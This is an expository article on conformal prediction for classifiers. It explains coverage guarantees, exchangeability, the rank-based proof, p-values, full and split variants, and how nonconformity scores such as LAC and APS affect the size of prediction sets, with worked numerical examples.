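# Conformal prediction for classification: prediction sets with guaranteed coverage, and their dependence on continuous scores

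## What a prediction set is and what its guarantee says

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that adds a measure of uncertainty to a machine-learning model's output. In classification, where a model assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, the method replaces the single answer with a prediction set, which is a set of candidate classes for that input. The user chooses an error level α beforehand, say 0.1, and the sets miss the true class with probability at most α. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) shows prediction sets for three photographs of fox squirrels, which grow larger as the squirrels get harder to recognise.

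The guarantee holds however poor the model is and whatever distribution the data come from, provided only that the cases are exchangeable. This means that reordering the new case and the labelled cases used to set the method's threshold leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable.

### Classifiers and their probabilities

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns one of K classes. Most neural networks arrive at the class by way of numbers. For each class k the network computes a real number zₖ, the logit, and the softmax function turns the K logits into positive values that add up to 1:

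softmax(z)ₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax values are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts the class with the largest value, and people usually read that value as the model's confidence, which is about two in three here.

The formula doesn't guarantee that this reading is correct, since it turns any K logits into numbers that look like probabilities. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define perfect calibration as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. For example, about 90 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.9 should be right. They compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy.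 A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy.

They attribute this to training. A network learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. Once it classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can still lower the loss by moving those probabilities closer to 1, and a large network has the capacity to keep doing so. In one of their training runs, the network's probabilities got worse as it overfitted the loss, even though its error on new images fell from 29% to 27%. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, still puts this loss first among the sources of miscalibration.

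Not every later network has this fault. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the newest image models of the time were among the best calibrated. But in *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) assembled nearly 2,000 experiments on images and tabular data, and they still describe modern classifiers as often poorly calibrated, with errors that can be more complicated than uniform overconfidence. Their benchmark compares methods that adjust the probabilities after training with a correction fitted on held-out data. These corrections often help a good deal, though Guo and colleagues regard perfect calibration as impossible in practice.

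Conformal prediction also uses held-out data. This step is called calibration too, which often causes confusion. The method leaves the probabilities unchanged and uses the held-out cases to decide how many classes to return.

### Sets, scores and coverage

Write C(X) for the prediction set of a new input X with true class Y. The guarantee is marginal coverage:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

This probability is an average over random draws of both the held-out cases and the new case. With α = 0.1, the target coverage is 90% in the long run, but coverage for a particular class or type of input can be lower.

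The method needs a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is larger the worse class y fits input x. A common choice is one minus the softmax value of y, which gives the three classes in the example above scores of 0.335, 0.755 and 0.910. The method also needs a calibration set of n labelled cases not used in training; Angelopoulos and Bates mention 500 as a moderate number. It scores the true class of each calibration case and sets a threshold q̂ so that roughly a share 1 − α of these scores are at or below it. The prediction set for a new input contains every class that scores at or below q̂. In the example, the set is empty if q̂ is 0.3, which the definition allows. It contains only the first class if q̂ is 0.5, the first two if it is 0.8, and all three if it is 0.95.

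A badly overconfident network assigns tiny probabilities to some true classes, so many calibration scores are near 1. This raises q̂ and makes the prediction sets larger. The coverage guarantee still holds, but the larger sets are less informative to the user.

### Set size, and the comparison with top-k lists

A procedure can reach its target coverage and still produce useless prediction sets. One that always returns all K classes has 100% coverage. One that ignores the input and returns all K classes with probability 1 − α, and the empty set otherwise, has coverage of exactly 1 − α. Conformal prediction does little better if its scores are random noise. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the set is then a random sample of the classes, just large enough to reach the target. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, that means about 900 classes.

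Set size, the number of classes in the set, also matters, because at equal coverage smaller sets are more informative. *Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021) surveys ways to trade error rate against size. The simplest is the top-k list, which always returns the k most probable classes. The ImageNet image recognition competition scored entries on their top five. If the class probabilities are the true ones and no set may hold more than k classes, this rule makes the fewest errors. If the limit applies only to the average size, the best rule is to include every class whose probability passes a common threshold, so that easy inputs get small sets and ambiguous inputs get large ones.

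A top-k list can also have high coverage, but its user can choose only the whole number k, not the error rate. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for three tasks: naming common objects photographed from awkward viewpoints (ObjectNet, 20 classes), labelling the emotion in Reddit comments (GoEmotions, 10 classes) and classifying names in Wikipedia sentences (Few-NERD, 10 classes). On ObjectNet, the model's first choice was right 83.3% of the time, and its top three choices contained the answer 95.0% of the time. A user who wants 90% coverage can try k = 2 but must accept whatever coverage that gives.

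For the comparison, they measured how often top-3 lists missed the true label on the calibration data, set α to that rate, and built conformal sets from the same model.

| Task | Target coverage | Coverage of conformal sets | Average size of conformal sets | Coverage of top-3 lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 93.5% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 95.0% |
| GoEmotions | 91.5% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 94.4% |
| Few-NERD | 97.9% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 98.3% |

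The conformal sets' coverage was within one percentage point of the target on every task, and the sets averaged fewer than three classes. The reduction in size compared with top-3 lists is clearest on Few-NERD, where coverage was nearly equal. It is less impressive on GoEmotions, because the top-3 lists' coverage was 2.6 percentage points higher.

Cresswell and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in which people did these tasks with no help, with top-3 lists or with conformal sets. People were more accurate with conformal sets than with top-3 lists on all three tasks, but those given sets were not always faster than those with no help. Accuracy may have improved because people could judge from a set's size how hard a case was, or because shorter sets left fewer wrong options to choose, but the trial does not separate these explanations.

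### What different models return

All of these examples start from a model that returns a probability for every class. This is convenient because each class has its own value, the values vary finely from input to input, and two cases almost never have exactly the same one. Classes can therefore enter a set one at a time as the threshold rises. Scores can also be numbers that aren't probabilities, such as the raw outputs of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier.

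A label-only classifier returns one class and nothing else. Examples include a system that hides its internal numbers and a person who gives only a verdict. The obvious score is 0 for the returned class and 1 for every other class, which does not separate plausible alternatives from implausible ones.

Language models compute probabilities over fragments of text, but someone using a model through a company's interface may not see them. That person can instead ask the same question several times and count how often each answer comes back, or ask for a confidence figure along with the answer.

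Such stated confidence is separate from the internal probabilities, and its quality varies a lot. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a calibrated random baseline. The task matters as much as the model. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy, while the worst model was 29 points too confident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering, the same model stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time.

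Conformal prediction can work despite the overconfidence, because the threshold adjusts for it. Coarse scores are harder to work around. In the question-answering test, models routinely put their confidence between 90 and 100 on a 100-point scale, so if they answer in whole numbers, many cases must share the same few scores. Counts over ten sampled answers have the same problem, because each answer's count can take only eleven values.

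The standard recipe for conformal classification starts with a softmax value for every class. The basic guarantee only bounds coverage from below, and the result that gives coverage exactly, in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026), requires that no two scores coincide. Yet Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates write there that the method works "without any assumptions at all on the model", and Angelopoulos and Bates present it as a way to make "any heuristic notion of uncertainty" from any model rigorous. If the method's usual forms need continuous outputs, in what sense does it work with any model?

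An extreme case shows that both descriptions can be true. If every class gets the same score for every input, all classes sit exactly at the threshold and enter the set, so coverage is 100%. The inequality P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α holds, as it does for any score, but coverage is well above the chosen 90% and the sets contain no information. How finely the score separates cases and classes determines whether coverage is close to the target and whether the sets are small enough to use. A label-only classifier produces only two score values, so it is close to this extreme. Scores based on a handful of sampled answers fall somewhere between those of a label-only classifier and softmax scores.

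### Origins

The method began with a yes/no measure in *Learning by Transduction* (1998), by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik. They worked with support vector machines, in which a small share of the training cases, called support vectors, determines the boundary between two classes. To test a candidate label, they added the new case to the data under that label, refitted the machine and checked whether the case had become a support vector. If few cases are support vectors, a correctly labelled new case will seldom be one, so a label that makes it one is suspect. They assumed data from a continuous distribution, which rules out two identical cases. A year later, in *Machine-Learning Applications of Algorithmic Randomness*, Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders (1999) objected that most learning algorithms output only "bare predictions", and tried graded measures based on how much weight each case carries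 in the fitted machine. On telling handwritten 2s from 7s, average confidence in the predictions rose from about 0.90 with the yes/no measure to 0.98 or more with the graded ones. These versions had to restart their computations for every new case. In *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (2002), Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues avoided this by training once on one part of the data and computing scores on the rest. This is split conformal prediction, now the most widely used version. They wrote it for numerical predictions, but it carries over to classes unchanged. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer (2005) set out the theory at book length in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, and Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" while they were writing it.

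## Calibrating the threshold, and why exchangeability gives coverage

Split conformal prediction starts from a collection of labelled data, which the user divides into two parts. Angelopoulos and colleagues first present it with half the data in each part, but other divisions work too. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on one part of the data and choose a nonconformity score s(x, y) based on its output.
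2. Compute the score of the true class for each of the n cases in the other part, the calibration set.
3. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold q̂.
4. For a new input x, compute the score of every class and return the classes that score no higher than q̂.

Suppose the score is one minus the softmax probability, α is 0.2, and nine calibration cases have scores 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.19, 0.24, 0.41, 0.72 and 0.90. The classifier gave the true class a probability of 0.97 in the case with score 0.03, but only 0.10 in the case with score 0.90. The threshold is the score at position k = ⌈0.8 × 10⌉ = 8, which is 0.72.

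The classifier now gives a new photograph the probabilities cat 0.55, fox 0.30, dog 0.10 and wolf 0.05. The four scores are 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95, and the prediction set is {cat, fox}. Other error levels give other sets for the same photograph:

| Error level α | Position k | Threshold q̂ | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 7 | 0.41 | empty |
| 0.20 | 8 | 0.72 | cat, fox |
| 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 | cat, fox, dog |
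| 0.05 | 10 | infinite | cat, fox, dog, wolf |

At α = 0.3, the prediction set is empty. A class needs a probability of at least 0.59 to be included, because the true class had at least that probability in seven of the nine calibration images, and the top class, cat, has only 0.55. An empty set always misses the true class, but at this level the method may miss 30% of the time. At α = 0.1, dog is included because its score exactly equals the threshold.

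The method uses only the order of the scores, so any strictly increasing transformation of the score leaves the sets unchanged. For instance, Angelopoulos and colleagues use minus the probability, which gives the same sets as one minus the probability.

### Exchangeability

Write Zᵢ = (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) for the i-th case, with the calibration cases numbered 1 to n and the new case n + 1. The cases are exchangeable if, for every permutation σ of these numbers,

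(Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁) has the same joint distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n+1)).

When the cases can take only countably many values, exchangeability means that a sequence of values has the same probability in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its values, and the order of the factors doesn't matter.

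Exchangeable draws need not be independent. Suppose someone picks 501 photographs at random from an archive of 10,000, has experts label 500 of them for calibration, and runs the classifier on the last one. No photograph can come up twice, so the draws depend on each other slightly. They are still exchangeable, whatever the archive contains and however its owners assembled it.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give a smaller example, a pair of values that are each 0 or 1. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) have probability 3/8 each, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) have probability 1/8 each. Swapping the two positions leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the pair is exchangeable. But the values are not independent, because the second value is 1 half the time overall and three quarters of the time when the first is 0.

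Exchangeable draws can also be positively dependent. In Pólya's urn, someone repeatedly draws a marble at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one black and one white marble, the chance of black then white is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, the same as white then black, while the chance of two blacks is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The draws are exchangeable even though drawing a colour makes it more likely on the next draw.

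A running count of heads in a series of coin tosses is not exchangeable. After two tosses the counts can be (0, 1), with probability 1/4, but never (1, 0), because a count doesn't go down. Any trend over time also breaks exchangeability. If a camera's lens gets dirtier every week, for example, the newest photograph is not interchangeable with last year's. A later section explains what happens to coverage in that case.

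The exchangeability condition does not apply to the training data, which only need to be independent of the calibration cases and the new case. For example, someone can train a classifier on studio photographs and calibrate it on phone photographs, provided the new inputs are also phone photographs.

The calibration cases, however, must not influence the score. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a user who keeps whichever of two trained models has the lower error on the calibration set. Coverage of 1 − α is then no longer guaranteed, because the chosen model may suit the calibration cases better than new ones, in which case the threshold is too low. Choosing between the models on separate data avoids the problem.

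### The proof of coverage

Let Sᵢ = s(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) be the score of the true class in case i. The prediction set contains the true class of the new input exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂. We cannot compute Sₙ₊₁ at prediction time because we do not know the true class, but we must prove that Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂ with probability at least 1 − α.

The scores S₁, …, Sₙ₊₁ are exchangeable, because each comes from applying one fixed function to one of n + 1 exchangeable cases.

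The threshold q̂ is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores. Let q* be the k-th smallest of all n + 1 scores, including the new one, and suppose for now that k is at most n. Then Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q̂ exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q*. If the new score is above q*, removing it from the full list leaves the k-th smallest score unchanged, so q̂ equals q* and the new score is also above q̂. If the new score is at or below q*, removing it can only raise the k-th smallest score or leave it unchanged, so q̂ ≥ q* and the new score is also at or below q̂.

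It remains to find the chance that Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q*. Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, give the intuition in terms of a "bag" of data. Suppose someone reveals the n + 1 cases in no particular order. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of them. At least k of the n + 1 scores are at or below q*, by the definition of q*, so

P(Y ∈ C(X)) = P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q*) ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

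The last step holds because k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.

If the scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, the test case's score for its true class is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to n + 1. The prediction set contains the true class when that rank is k or lower. With nine calibration cases and α = 0.2, k is 8, so coverage is 8/10, or 80%. Coverage given a particular set of nine calibration scores can be higher or lower.

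The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, and a bad classifier just gets a higher threshold. The inequality also holds for any number of cases n, not just in the limit of a large sample.

The proof doesn't require continuous scores either. If several scores equal q*, more than k scores may be at or below it, which can only raise coverage. The scores don't have to be numbers. *Full Conformal Prediction under Stochastic Non-Conformity Measure* (Sornwanee, 2026) proves the rank argument for any scale on which every two values can be compared, with ties allowed. A model that rated each class as a "good", "fair" or "poor" fit would therefore satisfy the same lower bound.

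### Why n + 1 and not n

Choosing the lowest threshold that misses at most a share α of the calibration cases can give coverage below the target of 1 − α. With ten calibration cases and α = 0.2, this rule allows two misses, so the threshold is the eighth-smallest score. If all scores are distinct, the new score is among the lowest eight of eleven with probability 8/11, or 72.7%. The conformal formula uses the ninth-smallest score instead, because ⌈0.8 × 11⌉ = 9, which raises coverage to 9/11, or 81.8%.

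Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the formula is equivalent to the obvious rule with the limit on the share of missed calibration cases lowered from α to α − (1 − α)/n. In this example the limit is 0.12, which allows one miss out of ten. The difference shrinks quickly as n grows, and with 1,000 calibration cases the obvious rule would still give 79.9% coverage.

The position k must be at most n for the threshold to be one of the calibration scores. This requires (1 − α)(n + 1) ≤ n, or

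α ≥ 1/(n + 1).

An error level of 0.1 therefore requires at least 9 calibration cases, 0.05 requires 19, 0.01 requires 99 and 0.001 requires 999. With fewer cases, the threshold is conventionally set to infinity and every class is returned, as in the last row of the table above. Even the largest calibration score would be too low a threshold, because the new score exceeds the largest of n distinct calibration scores with probability 1/(n + 1), which in these cases is greater than the error level.

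Software can also shift the position by one. Angelopoulos and Bates write the threshold as the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/n quantile of the calibration scores, and their sample code passes that fraction to the quantile function in NumPy, a Python library, with an option that rounds up. NumPy counts positions differently, so whenever k is less than n, the code returns the (k + 1)-th smallest score instead of the k-th. For the nine scores above, it returns 0.90 instead of 0.72. Coverage is still guaranteed, and with hundreds of calibration cases the sets will hardly change, but sorting the scores and taking the k-th one avoids the problem.

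### The same sets from p-values

The sets can also be built without a threshold. For each candidate class y, count the calibration scores that are at least as large as the score of y, and compute

p(y) = (1 + number of i ≤ n with Sᵢ ≥ s(x, y)) / (n + 1).

This is the conformal p-value of the class. It is small when the class fits the new input worse than the true classes fitted nearly all the calibration inputs. The prediction set contains the classes with p(y) > α. For the photograph above, the values are:

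| Class | Score | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.45 | 2 | 0.3 |
| fox | 0.70 | 2 | 0.3 |
| dog | 0.90 | 1 | 0.2 |
| wolf | 0.95 | 0 | 0.1 |

At α = 0.2 this again gives {cat, fox}. The two rules always agree, because p(y) ≤ α means that at least (1 − α)(n + 1) calibration scores are strictly below the score of y, which is equivalent to q̂ being below that score. The p-values also give the sets for all error levels at once. The cat and the fox leave the set when α reaches 0.3, the dog when it reaches 0.2, and the wolf when it reaches 0.1.

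The cat and the fox have the same p-value, although the classifier assigns the cat almost twice the probability. No calibration score lies between 0.45 and 0.70, so nine cases are too few to tell the two apart. The coverage guarantee is only that the p-value of the true class is at most α with probability at most α. A class's p-value is not the probability that the class is correct.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new case itself. Without it, the wolf would have a p-value of 0, and the method would exclude it at every error level based on nine cases. The same problem arose in permutation tests, which compare a statistic computed on the data with its values after shuffling. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that statisticians once commonly left out the 1, and that doing so can raise the false alarm rate far above the intended level in small samples.

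Conformal prediction is a permutation test. For each candidate label y, it tests the hypothesis that all n + 1 cases are exchangeable once the new case is given the label y. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, prefer this hypothesis to the one many authors use, that the new label is y. The prediction set keeps only the labels that the test does not reject. The exchangeability hypothesis is correct for the true label, so a valid test rejects that label with probability at most α. A wrong label usually makes the new case stand out from the rest.

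### Full conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction sets aside some of the labelled data for calibration, which leaves less for training. Training on all n cases and taking the threshold from their scores generally fails, because a model tends to fit its training cases better than new ones, so the threshold would be too low.

Full conformal prediction gets around this by treating the new case as a training case too. For every candidate class y, the method:

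1. adds the new input to the n labelled cases with y as its label,
2. trains the model on all n + 1 cases,
3. computes the score of every case from this model, and
4. keeps y if the new case's score is no higher than the k-th smallest of the other n scores.

Most of these training runs include a wrong label, but this doesn't affect the guarantee. Coverage depends only on whether the prediction set includes the true class, and in the run with the true class, the model is trained on n + 1 genuine cases, all treated alike. Their scores are therefore exchangeable, and the rest of the proof is the same as before. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the score function doesn't depend on the n + 1 cases because the model was trained beforehand.

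With 1,000 classes, full conformal prediction trains 1,000 models for each photograph, whereas the split version trains one model in total. However, the full version uses every labelled case for both training and calibration. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the smaller samples in the split version can make its prediction sets larger.

Full conformal prediction also needs a symmetric score, one that doesn't depend on the order of the n + 1 cases. Suppose the score is 1 for whichever case comes last in the list and 0 for all others. The new case always comes last, so its score is 1, while any finite threshold computed from the other scores is 0. The method then excludes every class, including the true one, so coverage is zero even if the data are independent draws.

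Tibshirani and colleagues show that coverage does not require a symmetric score. It holds for any score if the method compares the score's value on the actual ordering of the cases with its values on all (n + 1)! orderings. For nine labelled cases and one new one, this means 3,628,800 orderings for each candidate class. A symmetric score is more convenient because it gives only n + 1 values to compare, all from the same trained model.

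### Scores that involve chance

Neural network training usually starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order. Two runs on the same cases therefore give different models, so the score can't be strictly symmetric. Several papers relaxed the condition to require only that reordering the data leave the probability distribution of the score unchanged.

Sornwanee showed in 2026 that this is not enough. Of the five papers he found that state a condition for random scores, four make this mistake, including the well-known *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani, 2023). He works with a variant of full conformal prediction that computes each case's score from a separate training run that leaves that case out.

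Sornwanee's simplest counterexample has two labelled cases, one new case and an error level of 1/3. Both labelled cases get the same random number between 0 and 1 as their score, and the new case gets a second, independent one. Reordering the data doesn't change the distribution of any single score. But the new score is the largest of the three half the time, and the method then excludes the true class, so coverage is 50% when it should be at least 66.7%. His main counterexample produces the same failure with one scoring rule for all three cases.

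The relaxed condition constrains each score separately, but the proof requires the scores to be jointly exchangeable. Sornwanee's corrected condition allows the training runs to share some randomness. Given the shared part, the scores must be independent, and each score's distribution must not depend on the order of the data or on which run produced the score. Using fresh random numbers for every run satisfies this condition, as does using the same starting weights in every run and randomly reordering the data each time.

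Researchers often reuse one random seed for everything to make results reproducible, but this can break the condition. A seed typically selects positions in the list of cases, so reordering the list changes which cases it selects. If all n + 1 scores come from a single training run, as in the four steps above, randomly shuffling the cases before the run is enough.

This correction matters little for split conformal prediction. Any randomness in training ends before calibration begins, so the finished model is a fixed function. If computing the score involves randomness, as with answers sampled from a language model, using independent random numbers for each case preserves exchangeability, because we can treat each random number as part of its case.

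### Is every valid method conformal?

Any method whose prediction sets have coverage of at least 1 − α for every exchangeable distribution is a conformal method with some score, in the general form that compares all orderings. If its sets also don't depend on the order of the labelled cases, it is ordinary full conformal prediction with a symmetric score. This result goes back to the 2005 book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer. Tibshirani and colleagues derive it from theorems on hypothesis testing proved around 1950.

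Angelopoulos and colleagues give a direct proof for methods that ignore the order of the labelled cases. If we shuffle any n + 1 labelled cases at random, the resulting list is exchangeable, so the method must cover the last case with probability at least 1 − α. The last case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so if we hold out each case in turn and build its prediction set from the others, at least a fraction 1 − α of the sets contain the held-out label.

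We score a case 0 if its set contains its label and 1 if not. At least a fraction 1 − α of the n + 1 scores are 0, so the k-th smallest is 0. Full conformal prediction with this score therefore keeps exactly the labels that the original method keeps.

The proof starts from a complete method for building sets and encodes all of that method's information in a two-valued score. A classifier's yes-or-no output alone doesn't contain that information, so the proof doesn't show that a model with two-valued output can produce good sets.

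Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that someone unhappy with conformal prediction's results should look for a better score rather than another distribution-free method. They restrict this conclusion to methods that treat the labelled cases symmetrically. A variant that gives the cases fixed, unequal weights also has coverage under exchangeability, but it is not ordinary conformal prediction.

The theorem also does not cover methods that work only for independent draws from one distribution. In *Set and functional prediction*, Vovk (2025) says there are many more of these than conformal methods and considers it an open question whether any has a significant practical advantage.

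An example by Tibshirani and colleagues with two coin tosses shows where the difference comes from. In terms of prediction sets, the method sees one toss and predicts that the next will be the same. If the tosses are independent and heads has probability p, this is right with probability p² + (1 − p)², so coverage is at least 50% for every coin. But for the exchangeable pair described earlier, with probabilities 3/8 and 1/8, the two values agree only 25% of the time, so the method can't be conformal at α = 0.5.

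Such failures occur only in sequences that cannot continue indefinitely. By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent ones, so a method that works for independent draws works for it too. Pólya's urn, for example, can continue forever, and if it starts with one marble of each colour, the same prediction is right two thirds of the time.

Tibshirani and colleagues also prove which score is best. Suppose the cases are independent draws and p(y | x), the true probability of class y for input x, is always above zero. Among all methods with coverage for every exchangeable distribution, conformal prediction with the score 1/p(y | x) and random tie-breaking has the smallest average set size. Similar results were already known for very large samples, but this one holds for any n. The score 1/p(y | x) ranks classes and inputs in the same order as 1 − p(y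 | x), so one minus the softmax value would be an optimal score if the softmax values were the true probabilities.

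## Scores built from class probabilities

The coverage proof holds for every nonconformity score. The choice of score decides how large the sets are and which inputs get the larger ones. Most work on image classifiers uses one of four scores, and all four start from the softmax probabilities. Sort an input's probabilities so that p₍₁₎ is the largest, p₍₂₎ the next and so on, and write r for the rank of class y in this order. The scores of y are:

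- LAC (least ambiguous classifier): 1 − p₍ᵣ₎
- APS (adaptive prediction sets): p₍₁₎ + … + p₍ᵣ₋₁₎ + u·p₍ᵣ₎
- RAPS (regularised APS): the APS score + λ·max(0, r − m)
- SAPS (sorted APS): u·p₍₁₎ if r = 1, and p₍₁₎ + λ·(r − 2 + u) if r is 2 or more

LAC, the score used in the worked examples so far, uses only the class's own probability. APS adds up the probabilities of all classes ranked above y, plus a share u of y's own. To break ties, u is drawn at random between 0 and 1, once per input. RAPS adds a penalty of λ to the APS score for every rank beyond the m-th. SAPS keeps the largest probability and replaces all the others with the constant λ.

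The photograph from the previous section had probabilities of 0.55 for cat, 0.30 for fox, 0.10 for dog and 0.05 for wolf. With u = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and m = 1, its classes score as follows:

| Class | Probability | LAC | APS | RAPS | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| fox | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| dog | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| wolf | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 1.275 | 0.80 |

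For the fox, for example, the sum is 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.70 under APS and 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.60 under SAPS.

These columns are on different scales, so values can't be compared across them. The fox happens to score 0.70 under both LAC and APS, which means under LAC that the model gives the fox a probability of 30%, and under APS that the cumulative probability, counted from the most likely class down, reaches 70% at the fox. Each score therefore needs its own threshold, computed from the same calibration cases with the same formula. The LAC threshold of 0.72 from the earlier example gives {cat, fox}. Using that threshold with the other scores would give only the cat for RAPS and three classes for SAPS, with no coverage guarantee for either set.

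### Why LAC gives the smallest average sets

In *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) looked for the rule with the smallest average set size among those with coverage of at least 1 − α. They first assumed that the true class probabilities are known.

Adding class y to the set for input x raises the average set size in proportion to how often x occurs. It raises coverage by the same amount multiplied by p(y | x), the true probability of y given x. The coverage gained per unit of size is therefore p(y | x), and the best rule adds classes in decreasing order of this probability, across all inputs at once, until coverage reaches the target. Any other rule leaves out some class with a higher probability than one it includes, and swapping the two would raise coverage without increasing the average size. The best rule therefore applies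 the same probability cut-off to every input, which is the LAC rule. Sadinle and colleagues derive it from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the most powerful hypothesis test by the same reasoning.

The derivation assumes that no large group of cases has a probability exactly at the cut-off, because the rule would otherwise have to include part of the group at random. In practice, the model's probabilities are estimates. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if these estimates approach the true probabilities as the data grow, the average size of the LAC sets approaches the best possible value or falls below it. There is no similar guarantee for a model whose probabilities stay wrong.

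A single cut-off can cover hard inputs less often than easy ones, even when every probability is correct. Suppose half of all inputs are easy, with one class at 0.98, and half are hard, with classes at 0.50, 0.32, 0.10 and 0.08. To reach 90% coverage, LAC returns the top class for easy inputs and the top two for hard ones. Coverage is 98% on the easy inputs and 82% on the hard ones, which averages to 90%. The sets contain 1.5 classes on average. LAC keeps the sets for hard inputs small because another class would add little coverage there. It can also miss most cases of a rare class, because such a class seldom has a high probability.

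LAC can also return empty sets. Sadinle and colleagues simulated three overlapping classes of points in the plane and used a separate cut-off for each class. At 80% coverage per class, points in one region of the plane had empty sets. The region was smaller at 90% and disappeared at 95%. They interpreted an empty region as a sign that the classes are well separated for the chosen error level, so the user could choose a lower one. Empty regions can also appear around anomalous inputs that fit no class.

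The simplest way to eliminate empty sets is to add the model's top class to each one. This cannot reduce coverage, and the average set size exceeds that of the best rule without empty sets by at most the fraction of inputs whose sets were empty. But a single label can hide real ambiguity about those inputs. Sadinle and colleagues therefore also propose gradually lowering the cut-offs, wherever this adds the fewest classes, until no set is empty.

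### Why APS spends more classes on hard inputs

APS is meant to spread coverage evenly over inputs. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, start from an imaginary classifier that knows the true probabilities. For each input, it adds classes from most to least probable until their total probability reaches 1 − α. This gives the smallest set that contains the true class with probability 1 − α for that input, which is one class for an easy input and may be many for a hard one.

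The APS score turns this rule into a form that conformal prediction can use. If the probabilities are correct, the true class's score is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1 for every input. About 90% of calibration scores are then below 0.9, so the threshold for α = 0.1 is close to 0.9 and coverage is close to 90% on both easy and hard inputs. The distribution of LAC scores, however, depends on the input. In the example above, the true class of an easy input nearly always scores 0.02, while that of a hard input scores at least 0.50.

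At a threshold of 0.9, the hard inputs in the example get their third class 80% of the time, depending on u, for an average of 2.8 classes. Easy inputs get one class 92% of the time and an empty set otherwise. The empty sets bring coverage on easy inputs down to the target, since always returning the top class would give 98%. The average size over all inputs is 1.86 classes, compared with 1.5 for LAC at the same overall coverage, but coverage on the hard inputs rises from 82% to 90%.

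When the probabilities are wrong, this evenness is no longer guaranteed, though marginal coverage still holds. Romano and colleagues simulated ten-class data in which a fifth of the inputs were harder than the rest, set α = 0.1, and measured coverage on the slice of inputs where each method did worst. Coverage there was well below 90% for a score that uses only the class's own probability, as LAC does, even with the true probabilities. APS reached 90% with the true probabilities, almost reached it with a support vector classifier, and fell slightly short with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, every method tested fell short when the probabilities came from a random forest, and APS also produced the largest sets. With a neural network, APS reached the target with sets about as large as the others.

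### The long tail and the ImageNet experiments

Romano and colleagues worked with datasets of about ten classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000, APS can produce very large prediction sets. Suppose a network gives ten classes a combined probability of 0.90 and spreads the remaining 0.10 evenly over the other 990, about 0.0001 each. If the APS threshold is 0.95, the set must include half of that remainder, or about 500 classes. The network has no real evidence for any of them, and their order is mostly noise. LAC avoids this problem because it scores each class by its own probability, so a class with a probability of 0.0001 is excluded unless the threshold is extremely close to 1.

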